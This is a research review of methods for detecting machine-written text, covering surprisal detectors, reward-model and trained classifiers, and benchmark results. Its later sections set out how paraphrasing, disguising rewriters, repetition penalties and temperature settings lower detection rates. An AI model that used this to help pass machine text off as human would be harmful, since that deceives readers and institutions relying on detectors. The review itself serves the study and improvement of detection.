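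Even among matched pairs, some capture the imprint of tuning much better than others. On news, stories and abstracts, LAPD's average AUROC was above 0.99 with Llama 2, 0.97 with Llama 3.1, 0.93 with GPT-J and 0.89 with Falcon. A shared recipe may explain why the imprint carries over to other companies' models.

### Reward models as detectors

Another way to test the rival account is to measure the reward directly. Preference tuning trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so a reward model might score an assistant's text above human writing. Lee and colleagues found that it often does. An open reward model with no training in detection separated GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for log-likelihood and 0.96 for Fast-DetectGPT.

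The same reward model did better on stories than it did on average across stories, news and biomedical answers. Its average AUROC on GPT-4's text was 0.79, and it caught only 17% of that text at a false positive rate of 1%. Lee and colleagues therefore trained it further to prefer ChatGPT's answers to human answers, while limiting how far its scores on its original preference data moved. They also trained it to give intermediate scores to human answers that a language model had partly rephrased. The resulting detector, ReMoDetect, had an average AUROC of 0.98 and caught 77% of GPT-4's text at the same false positive rate.

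ReMoDetect gets most of its accuracy at a low false positive rate from training on labelled examples, so it belongs with the trained classifiers. But it generalised unusually well. On Claude 3 Opus's stories, it had an AUROC of 0.995, while a conventional classifier trained on the same ChatGPT answers had 0.24, far worse than guessing. Starting from a reward model evidently helped, though the two detectors also differed in how they were trained.

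ReMoDetect also worked on models that had never been trained against a reward model. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on Phi-3, a Microsoft family tuned with DPO, and from 0.94 to 0.99 on a version of OLMo with supervised fine-tuning only. Lee and colleagues think that supervised fine-tuning teaches human preferences indirectly, through the choice of example answers. It is equally possible that ReMoDetect had learned ChatGPT's style and that the other models share it.

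Liu and colleagues found that reward models do not generally score machine text above human text. On DetectRL, the reward model that Lee and colleagues started from averaged 69 out of 100 on a mixture of AUROC and F1. Two newer ones, which do well at judging chatbot answers, averaged 49 and 38, and their AUROCs in most tests were close to 0.5. Reward models learn to choose between answers to the same prompt, often both written by AI, so their training does not require them to rank an assistant's news article above a journalist's.

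Liu and colleagues instead compute the reward from a public pair of models, using the log-ratio from the DPO formula. They call the method IRM, for implicit reward model. Because they score every text with an empty prompt, the result is the same quantity as the alignment imprint. With a pair of Llama 3.2 models of only a billion parameters each, IRM averaged 92 on DetectRL. Binoculars averaged 88 with the same pair, log-likelihood under the tuned model averaged 77, and ReMoDetect averaged 86.

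The low-surprisal account does not easily explain another of their results. When they switched the scoring model from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 to the base version, the average for log-likelihood fell from 77 to 66, and with Gemma 2 it fell from 73 to 66. If machine text were simply predictable, scoring it with a base model should work about as well as scoring it with the tuned version. Wu and colleagues found no such advantage for the tuned model with Llama 2, so this result also depends on the model pair or the texts.

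IRM is as sensitive as LAPD to the choice of models. Its average was 77 with Gemma 2, just below Binoculars, and 70 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The previous generation did better in both families, with 84 for the first Gemma and 83 for Qwen2. This may be because newer base models were pretrained on a great deal of assistant text, which would leave less for tuning to change. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

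The score also has two practical weaknesses. Because it is a sum over tokens, the best threshold shifts almost linearly with the length of the text. The score also separates human from machine text less well when a language model has polished the human writing. The AUROC on tests with such texts was 0.85, compared with 0.94 or more when the human texts had gone through a paraphrasing or translation program. The score measures only wording, and a polished text has an assistant's wording even though its author is human.

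### What trained classifiers respond to

Smirnov defends a version of the low-surprisal account for trained classifiers. He argues that training a classifier to detect machine text mostly amplifies the underlying language model's existing representation of how typical a text is. In one experiment, light grammar correction raised the estimated probability that essays by non-native writers were machine-written by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as it did for fluent native writing. The correction mainly changed how predictable the prose was, while the author stayed the same.

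His main evidence comes from generators the classifier had not seen in training. When he selected human and machine texts that were equally typical by the classifier's internal measure, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On news similar to its training data, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. So typicality matters most when the text comes from an unfamiliar model.

But typicality in this sense differs from surprisal. Selecting texts with equal perplexity under a separate language model hardly affected the classifier, which still had an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen generators. Smirnov regards perplexity as a poor proxy for the internal measure. The result also fits the rival account, because the internal measure points in much the same direction as the difference between average machine text and average human text. Matching texts on the internal measure may therefore remove an assistant's style along with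 predictability.

### Removing part of the change inside the model

All these comparisons start from finished texts, in which predictability and an assistant's style are mixed. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) intervened in the model instead. They first had tuned models and their base versions continue the same human-written openings, and kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

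The tuned models received chat instructions and the base models received plain text, which could have caused part of the gap in detection rates. When three of the pairs received identical plain-text prompts, the tuned versions' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

The researchers then calculated the difference between each tuned model's average internal activity and that of its base version. This difference defines a direction in the space of the model's internal states. If tuning makes text detectable partly by shifting the model's internal states along this direction, cancelling the shift should make the text harder to detect.

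Pangram originally flagged at least 95% of the texts from each of the 11 models. With the direction removed, its rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven models and by 36 for an eighth. In tests on four models, removing any of five random directions lowered the rate by no more than 1.6 points. This experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished texts, because the model and its prompts stayed the same and only one product of tuning was removed.

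An AI judge rated the altered models' texts as less fluent and relevant than ordinary tuned text, so some of the drop could reflect damage to the writing. But the judge still preferred them to the base models' texts in about two-thirds of comparisons for fluency and 95% for relevance, so the intervention had not simply turned the assistants back into base models.

Because Pangram's verdicts had helped the researchers choose the direction, other detectors are a fairer test. Binoculars' detection rate fell for nine of the 11 models, by 4 to 59 points, so the same internal change seems to affect both an assistant's style and how surprising its text is. The two effects can differ in size, though. For Gemma-2-9B, Pangram's rate fell by 98 points and Binoculars' by 21. In the smaller test on four models, Fast-DetectGPT's rate changed by less than 7 points for three, while Pangram's fell by 70 or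 more for all four. Most of what Pangram detected in those three models' text must therefore be something other than the low surprisal that Fast-DetectGPT measures.

After the intervention, Pangram still flagged about nine in ten texts from the three remaining models, Tulu 3, OLMo 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5. Anand and colleagues suggest that the effect of tuning varies in strength between models and that a single direction may not capture all of it. They also can't attribute the effect to a particular part of tuning, because the directions come from finished models, which combine the effects of example answers, preferences and safety training.

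## Does low surprisal still give away current models?

Low surprisal identified text from the assistants of 2022 and 2023, but it seems to be a poor guide to text from late-2025 models. In one recent test, two surprisal-based detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, did little better than guessing, or worse, in three of five genres. Commercial classifiers caught most of the same texts, so the texts still differed from human writing in ways that the two detectors missed.

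### An inversion in name only

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026), a benchmark, found that machine text was less surprising than human text. It reports a "critical polarity inversion" in detectors based on perplexity and calls the direction of the signal counter-intuitive, which could wrongly suggest that machine text had become the more surprising of the two.

The benchmark uses two collections of answers to questions. One pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, the other pairs human answers with Mistral-7B-Instruct's, and the researchers matched the lengths to within 20%. They scored the answers with five small base models, three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo. Under the smallest GPT-2, the median perplexity was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's, a gap of about 2 bits per token. On the Mistral collection, the medians were 40.4 and 18.0, a gap of 1.2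 bits. With every scoring model, the machine median was between 24% and 45% of the human median.

GLTR and plain likelihood have always relied on machine-generated text having low surprisal. The "inversion" appears only if high perplexity is expected to indicate a machine. A score built on that expectation would have an AUROC of about 0.09, and reversing its sign gives 0.91. With the sign reversed, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 across the five scoring models and both collections. The size of the scoring model hardly mattered. The largest GPT-2, with 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, did slightly worse on ChatGPT's answers and slightly better on Mistral's.

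These results are good evidence about GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Baidya and colleagues leave Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 to future work. They also sampled Mistral's answers with settings that favour likely tokens, which lowers surprisal regardless of any effect from tuning.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) introduces a detector that measures how much a text's perplexity changes when its words are shuffled. Its false positive rate was about 0.1%, roughly a seventeenth of Fast-DetectGPT's. But the test texts came from RAID, whose generators also date from 2023 or earlier.

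### A real reversal

The broadest results on newer models come from a company that sells a competing detector. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, the company's technical report, describe tests on five genres, each with 1,000 human texts and 1,000 from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Binoculars used Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The table gives AUROCs, except in the fourth column:

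| Genre | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Caught by Binoculars at a 1% false positive rate | Pangram 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 0.73 | 0.84 | 41.9% | 1.00 |
| Creative writing | 0.74 | 0.82 | 22.4% | 0.96 |
| Product reviews | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 0.93 |
| Paper reviews | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.0% | 0.93 |

With 1,000 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013. Binoculars' 0.49 on paper reviews is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but the three values between 0.40 and 0.42 are far too low to be due to chance. In those cases, the detector tended to rank machine text as more human than the human text.

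Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both compare a text's surprisal with its expected value under the scoring model. A low AUROC therefore means that the machine texts had higher surprisal relative to that expected value than the human texts did, but not necessarily higher surprisal outright. Adam and colleagues report no raw perplexities.

These results call for caution because GPTZero has an interest in showing that free methods fail, and because an appendix describes different datasets from the main text for the same genres, including abstracts that Mistral wrote for RAID. The appendix is probably left over from an earlier version, since the main text names the four newer models, but the mismatch makes the results harder to check.

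*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) independently reports a similar result. Binoculars flags text that scores below its published threshold of 0.854, and it flagged none of Claude Opus 5's 400 ordinary outputs, which averaged 0.997.

### Why the signal might have reversed

Adam and colleagues blame the age of the scoring models. They argue that zero-shot detectors need an open model whose predictions match the commercial generator's, and that Llama 2's no longer do. They don't score the same texts with a newer model to test this.

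The scorer's age alone can't explain poor detection. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and in the March 2026 benchmark it still separated human answers from those of models three or four years newer. Llama 2 is only about two and a half years older than GPT-5.2. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Binoculars with the same Llama 2 pair had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on all five benchmark sets, although those texts were mostly older. A growing mismatch between scorer and generator is plausible, but it would have to involve what newer models write, not just when developers trained them.

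Vocabulary is one possible cause. If raters or reward models give higher scores to words to which an old base model assigns low probability, tuning raises surprisal, as it did in the worked example with reversed rewards. The formula for surprisal under a stand-in model shows roughly how strong this preference would have to be. Suppose human writing has an entropy of 3.0 bits per token and a divergence of 0.6 bits from the scoring model, for an average surprisal of 3.6 bits. An assistant with an entropy of 1.5 bits would exceed that only if its divergence from the scoring model were more than 2.1 bits, while one with an entropy of 2.5 bits would need more than 1.1 bits. A reversal is therefore much easier to produce if newer assistants also have higher entropy than older ones.

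Assistants do have unusual preferences. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they use nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often as people do. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes a study by *The Economist* that found more Latinate suffixes in machine than in human prose. But a word that assistants overuse isn't necessarily surprising where they use it. To test the explanation, we would need to know which tokens contribute the extra surprisal in, say, the scientific abstracts, and the GPTZero report doesn't show this.

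Hidden reasoning could also raise the average surprisal of a model's answers, but only if it leads the model to less obvious wording or content, for example because the model rejected its first idea. Many current models write a long private draft before answering, and the detector sees only the answer. A word that follows naturally from the draft may look arbitrary without it. But if the model would have given the same range of answers without the draft, their average surprisal wouldn't change.

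The detector doesn't see the user's prompt. This was already true in 2023, when Binoculars coped well with requests for odd styles, so the missing prompt can explain a new failure only if prompts have changed. Prompts may have become more detailed. A product review is harder for the detector to predict if the prompt specified its facts, tone and structure than if the prompt asked for any review at all. Adam and colleagues used several kinds of prompt but don't break the results down by prompt.

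None of these explanations has direct support yet. Any explanation also has to account for why the effect was much smaller for essays and stories than for abstracts and reviews. Predictable human writing might explain the result for scientific abstracts, but it is a less natural explanation for product reviews, which people often write informally.

### How commercial classifiers learn

Trained classifiers don't require choosing a scoring model, but they depend heavily on their training examples. Baidya and colleagues trained several on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on Mistral's. The classifiers' ranking of texts carried over much better than their thresholds. RoBERTa's AUROC fell only from 0.999 to 0.974, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80% because it assigned many unfamiliar human answers a high probability of being machine-written. DeBERTa, a similar classifier, had an AUROC of 0.88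 and an accuracy of 57% in the same test.

Commercial developers try to solve this with much more data and a careful choice of examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) is Pangram's account of its own method. The company began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. Generating a machine counterpart for each would have been too expensive, and most would have taught the classifier little. It learned to tell typical examples apart very quickly, and after that, adding random examples no longer improved its accuracy.

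Pangram therefore used hard-negative mining, which means searching for human texts that the classifier gets wrong:

1. Train a first version on a modest set of human and machine texts.
2. Run it on the large human pool and collect the documents it wrongly flags.
3. Have language models write a "mirror" of each one, a text on the same subject and in a similar form.
4. Add both to the training set and train again.

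Training on mirrors makes shortcuts less useful to a classifier. If the classifier has wrongly flagged a formulaic hotel review, it is next trained on that review, labelled human, alongside its mirror, a machine-written review of much the same content. It can't classify both correctly by treating formulaic writing as a sign of machine generation, so it has to learn some finer difference in the writing. A surprisal detector, by contrast, applies the same formula to every text and can't learn from its false positives.

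The makers report that the approach reduced the bias against second-language writers. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of training, and the classifier flagged none of them, whereas the seven detectors in Liang and colleagues' study flagged 61% on average. Zero errors in 91 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so larger sets are more informative. The classifier flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities.

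The classifier also worked on some unfamiliar material. Trained without any emails, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron and missed about 2% of machine-written imitations. On seven open models absent from training, it caught at least 99.6% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%. All seven were assistants or other fine-tuned models, so this is little evidence of how well it would detect the base-model text that commercial detectors mostly miss.

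GPTZero's current product is also a neural network that learns from labelled examples. Adam and colleagues list about 28.6 million training documents, more than half of them news. Much of their effort goes into removing accidental clues. In one public dataset, for instance, the human abstracts were all lower case with stray spaces around punctuation, while the machine abstracts were formatted normally. A classifier could score almost perfectly on such data from the formatting alone.

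GPTZero classifies documents as human, AI or mixed, with separate subclasses for human text polished by a model and machine text rephrased by a model. It also relabels some low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts as human, which reduces false accusations but misses more machine text. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may generalise poorly to weaker generators such as GPT-2 and OPT, both base models.

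### Makers' tests and independent ones

Each company's tests favour its own product. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested 1,976 documents and measured 99% accuracy for Pangram. GPTZero missed 10% of the machine texts, and Originality.ai, a third commercial classifier, wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. In the GPTZero report, GPTZero caught 97.4% to 99.7% of machine texts, depending on the genre, and Pangram caught 87.2% to 99.8%.

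Even a single company's figures can be hard to reconcile. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 has an AUROC of 0.9916, misses only 0.34% of machine texts, and flags four human texts in 100,000. If the detector reaches its verdict by applying a threshold to its score, those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.9966 on the same texts. The figures must therefore come from different test sets or different scores.

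Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, provide a larger outside test. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, novels, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length. These are the ranges of error rates across genres, and for missed texts across generators too:

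| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

The commercial products had their highest miss rates on short reviews. RoBERTa did badly throughout, so training a classifier isn't enough by itself. It was trained on text from a 2019 base model, which poorly represents text from 2025 assistants.

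These rates are close to a best case, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold for each genre using the same passages they used to measure errors. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.000 on novels. A user wouldn't know these values in advance and would normally rely on the product's default. When the researchers capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing much of its ability to catch machine text.

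GPTZero has since rerun what it calls the Chicago Booth benchmark, apparently the same test, and reports accuracy of 99.5% for GPTZero, 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai. Originality.ai's figure is much worse than Jabarian and Imas's error rates would suggest, which could be due to a different threshold or version of the product.

Epoch AI tested newer generators and used the detectors' default verdicts, which is closer to how people use detectors. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 established authors and split evenly between blogs, fiction and science. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts. Each model wrote pieces imitating a particular author's style, then wrote on the same topics from a brief, plain request. The researchers removed titles and headings so the detectors couldn't rely on them.

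| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine, plain request, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Detection was almost perfect on text that 2026 models wrote in response to plain requests. This is the clearest evidence that current assistants still write recognisably, at least by default. Zero false flags in 495 human-written passages is also a good result, but the true rate could still be around 0.6%, and the passages weren't all independent because each author contributed several. Originality.ai had 19 false flags, 16 of them on fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%.

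Imitation raised the miss rate to between 10% and 18%. Because the models and topics stayed the same, this is a fairly direct test of how the prompt affects trained classifiers. A different instruction hid some of the traces they look for, but they still caught at least four in five imitations. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

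Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three products, which missed 24% to 29% of imitations, compared with 1% to 5% for fiction. The dense, noun-heavy style that assistants use by default may be closer to how scientists write. In the GPTZero report, Binoculars also did worse on scientific abstracts than on any other kind of text, but the two tests used different texts and detectors, and neither shows a common cause.

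### Which detectors still depend on surprisal

Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and Luminol-AIDetect are built on surprisal. DivEye also depends on surprisal, its only input, even though it trains on labelled texts. It may be more durable than detectors that average surprisal, because it uses the variation within a text. In the March 2026 benchmark, the variation in perplexity between sentences was one of the most useful features in a classifier that used more than 60 features.

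Sources disagree about whether GPTZero relies on perplexity. Emi and Spero assumed in 2024 that it does, and Epoch AI assumes the same. In its 2026 report, however, the company describes a deep network that learns from labelled text. It says it chose this design because, on familiar kinds of text, it outperforms methods based on statistics like perplexity. The perplexity description probably fits an earlier version. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection of text.

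Pangram's makers say they give it no surprisal scores. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) explain that version 3.3.2 is a language model that the company fine-tuned to classify text, with no hand-made features. The network may still use predictability, since a language model could compute something like it internally, as Smirnov argues for trained classifiers in general.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to find out what it represents. A probe on the second layer separated human from machine text with 83% accuracy. They think this reflects word choice, since counts of individual words work fairly well for detection. By layer 24, accuracy was 100%, although the test set had only 100 texts.

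Another probe identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which of six model families had written a text, compared with 17% for guessing. Pangram 3.3.2's training data did not include labels for the generator. A measure of predictability alone would be unlikely to distinguish Claude from Gemini so well, so the network probably represents more specific writing habits. It is less certain that it uses them to classify text as human or machine-written, because Pangram 3.2 encoded the families less clearly than version 3.1 but was better at that classification.

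Anand and colleagues' intervention on tuned models is stronger evidence. For three models, it made the text much harder for Pangram to detect but barely changed how well Fast-DetectGPT detected it. Together with the test on plain requests, this makes it likely that the best commercial classifiers now depend mainly on the style that tuning produces, whether or not that style is predictable.

Style changes too. In the *Economist* study that Gruber quotes, Claude was the only model that still used more em dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or the other models. The models also used fewer commas and semicolons than people and wrote longer sentences. A classifier that had learned to associate dashes with ChatGPT would need new examples after such a change, even if ChatGPT's text had become no more surprising.

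## Why do paraphrasing and changed sampling settings defeat detectors?

Detectors rely on a text's wording. Sampling settings change that wording as the model writes, by altering how often it picks less likely words, and paraphrasing changes it afterwards, by substituting another writer's words. Both can hide machine text from a detector, but neither reliably makes the text more like human writing.

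### When a second model chooses the words

A paraphraser is a program, usually a language model, meant to rewrite a text without changing its meaning. The original model still supplies the content, but the paraphraser chooses the words. The paraphraser therefore becomes the generator g in the formula for average surprisal under a scoring model p, H(g) + KL(g‖p). A detection threshold that worked for the original model's text may not work for the paraphrased version.

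DetectGPT is especially vulnerable to paraphrasing because it relies on a text being more probable than slightly rewritten copies of itself. In the earlier example, the original had a log-probability of −300 and its copies averaged −320, a difference of 20. A paraphrase is in effect one more copy. If its log-probability is −320 and rewritten copies of it average −325, the difference shrinks to 5.

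Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on paraphrased text in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser on different English translations of the same novels, so it learned to replace one human translator's wording with another's. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2 XL passages before paraphrasing, 28.7% after light rewriting, and 4.6% after heavy rewriting that also reordered the content.

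GPT-2 XL is a base model, so this drop doesn't come from erasing the effects of tuning. Other drops in the study are smaller, partly because the detectors of early 2023 were already inaccurate. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of unaltered text from OPT-13B, a larger base model. OpenAI's own classifier caught 40.5% of long answers by text-davinci-003, a tuned model, and 38.1% after the heaviest rewriting.

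*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that paraphrasing lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252. DetectGPT usually scored the paraphrased text as more human than real human text. The paraphrases still differed from human writing, but in the opposite direction from the difference DetectGPT relies on. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 0.75 on these texts but ruin detection of unaltered machine text.

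### Which detectors survive rewriting?

Larger benchmarks show that the damage depends on the detector. In DetectRL, Wu and colleagues altered machine texts in several ways. Their paraphrases came from Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser, from translation into another language and back, and from language models asked to polish the text. The table gives AUROCs:

| Machine texts | Zero-shot detectors, average | Binoculars | Trained classifiers, average |
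| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| With misspellings and swapped words | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Mixed with sentences from other sources | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Misspellings and swapped words harmed zero-shot detectors more than paraphrasing did, because a misspelt word has very high surprisal. Adding such errors to machine-generated text lowered the AUROC of a detector based on average token rank from 0.84 to 0.08. Adding them to the human texts instead raised it to 0.996, because the detector was responding to the errors regardless of who wrote the text.

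The trained classifiers had an advantage because they had been trained on texts altered in the same ways. But one of them, a RoBERTa model, still reached an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on paraphrases when it was trained only on unaltered text. It scored 64 on misspellings and swapped words. Paraphrasing evidently leaves intact much of what a classifier learns to recognize in unaltered machine text.

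In RAID, Dugan and colleagues used the same paraphraser that had defeated DetectGPT, and some detectors got better. These are the percentages of machine texts caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 47.2 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| RADAR, trained against a paraphraser | 70.9 | 67.3 |
| Originality | 85.0 | 96.7 |
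| Larger classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 72.9 |

Dugan and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the age of the models involved. The paraphraser is built on T5, which dates from about the same time as GPT-2 and was trained on similar data, so paraphrasing may have made the texts more like the classifier's training examples. Detectors had also missed many of the unaltered texts, such as base-model text with oddly varied wording. A paraphraser that replaced the odd words with ordinary ones would make those texts easier to detect.

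Trained classifiers aren't always so robust. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of matched rewriting tests, cites an experiment in which classifiers that were almost perfect on ChatGPT's answers lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy after the answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased.

In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on data that included deliberately altered machine texts but no altered human texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still caught only 48.8% of machine texts after sentence-level rewriting. Their second detector, which converts each text to a standard form and measures how much had to change, caught 82.6%. If it was trained on the same mixture, it could have learned to treat any sign of editing as a sign of a machine, and so could mistake edited human writing for machine text.

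### What a tuned paraphraser leaves behind

An assistant rewrites text in the same style it uses when writing from scratch. Its entropy is low, and its wording tends to be closer to other assistants' than to a base model's. Passing one assistant's text through another therefore replaces one tuned style with a similar one. Krishna and colleagues trained their paraphraser on human translations, so it added less of that style.

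Paraphrasing human texts makes them look more machine-made to trained classifiers, which is good evidence for these traces. When Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the human texts in DetectRL, the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. Paraphrasing the machine texts had lowered it by less than 0.01.

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) summarises a similar result from *ARB*. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged 91–94% of text that a model had written directly and 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. The second range is low for a detection rate, but at least 15 times the 1% rate for untouched human text. Those flags are errors if the detector is supposed to identify who had the ideas, but not if it is supposed to identify who chose the words.

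Wang and colleagues also followed the same content through two rounds of rewriting. They began with 92 passages of prose from US federal agencies. Four assistants rewrote them on instructions to sound like a typical language model, and then a model designed to disguise machine text rewrote the results. The table gives each detector's AUROC against the human originals:

| Detector | After the first rewriting | After the disguise |
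| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, a general decision model asked who wrote the text | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Three of the five detectors did better after the text was disguised than before. Jev did best on both sets, but it also classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written at its natural threshold of one half, so it isn't ready to support accusations.

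On the 38 passages that models from 2026 had rewritten, the AUROCs of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were below 0.4 even before the disguise. Both had also ranked recent assistants' scientific abstracts and reviews as no more machine-like than human ones. Rewriting may have lowered the AUROCs further, because the assistants had to keep the human author's names, figures and quotations, which are often the most surprising tokens in an official text. The assistants were also told to write stereotyped prose, so these passages are a poor guide to what they produce by default.

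### Temperature, nucleus sampling and repetition penalties

Changing the sampling settings alters a model's text without a separate paraphrasing step. The simplest setting is temperature (T). The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours likely tokens, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

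Take the four-option example again, with each option a single token. A temperature of 1.5 changes the tuned probabilities as follows:

| | A, B, C, D | Entropy | Surprisal under the base model | Imprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.85 bits | 1.85 bits | −0.44 bits |
| Tuned model | 0.73, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.14 | 1.50 | +0.36 |
| Tuned model, temperature 1.5 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06 | 1.53 | 1.65 | +0.04 |

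The imprint here compares the tuned and base models at a temperature of 1. Sampling at the higher temperature closes about two-fifths of the gap between tuned and base text, whether a detector measures surprisal or the imprint.

Raising the temperature doesn't undo tuning, though. The tuned probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) exp(r/β), so at temperature T they become proportional to π₀(y)^(1/T) exp(r/(βT)). Temperature weakens the influence of the base model and of the raters' preferences by the same factor, so the options stay in the order tuning gave them. Undoing the tuning would mean removing only the raters' influence. In the version of the example where raters liked unlikely text, tuning raised D's probability from 0.10 to 0.37, making it the most likely option. At a temperature of 1.5, D is still the most likely, with a probability of 0.33.

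At each step, nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a share of 0.9, the base model in the example keeps A, B and C, while the tuned model keeps only A and B. The tuned model's entropy falls from 1.14 bits to 0.75, so this setting usually helps detectors that look for low surprisal.

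Before the softmax step, a repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The version that Dugan and colleagues describe divides the score by a constant. Suppose a word already used has a score of 6 and an unused one has a score of 5. The first is about 2.7 times as likely, but dividing its score by 1.2 makes the two equally likely. The penalty applies to "the" and "of" as much as to an overused adjective. Those two words are so common in English that avoiding them soon produces choices to which a scoring model assigns very low probability.

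### How much sampling settings matter

RAID includes text from greedy decoding and from sampling at the model's raw probabilities, each with and without a repetition penalty where the model allowed one. Greedy text was easier to detect across subject areas and generators. The penalty lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points under either strategy. Some combinations of model and setting defeated a detector completely, as these results on news articles show:

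| Detector | Highest detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0.1% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (GPT-4, greedy) | 0% (MPT, sampling with penalty) |
| Originality | 100% (ChatGPT, sampling) | 14% (MPT, greedy with penalty) |
| RADAR | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 40.3% (Mistral, sampling with penalty) |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 100% (GPT-2, greedy) | 6.7% (GPT-4, sampling) |

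The two columns differ in the generator as well as the setting. For the first three detectors, the highest rate is on a tuned model and the lowest is on a base model, so tuning accounts for some of the difference. The last row is simpler to explain because that classifier was trained only on GPT-2's text.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, kept the generator fixed. They used Llama-3.2-3B with 37 combinations of sampling method and setting, and compared the results with 2,000 human texts. For some detectors, AUROC ranged from 0.99 to 0.01 depending on the setting. The researchers also measured how predictable and how varied the texts were. The last column gives the average length, in words, of a stretch of text before its share of distinct words drops below 72%:

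| Text | Perplexity | Words before variety drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 14 | 95 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 28 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 39 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 38 | 121 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,049 | 7,081 |
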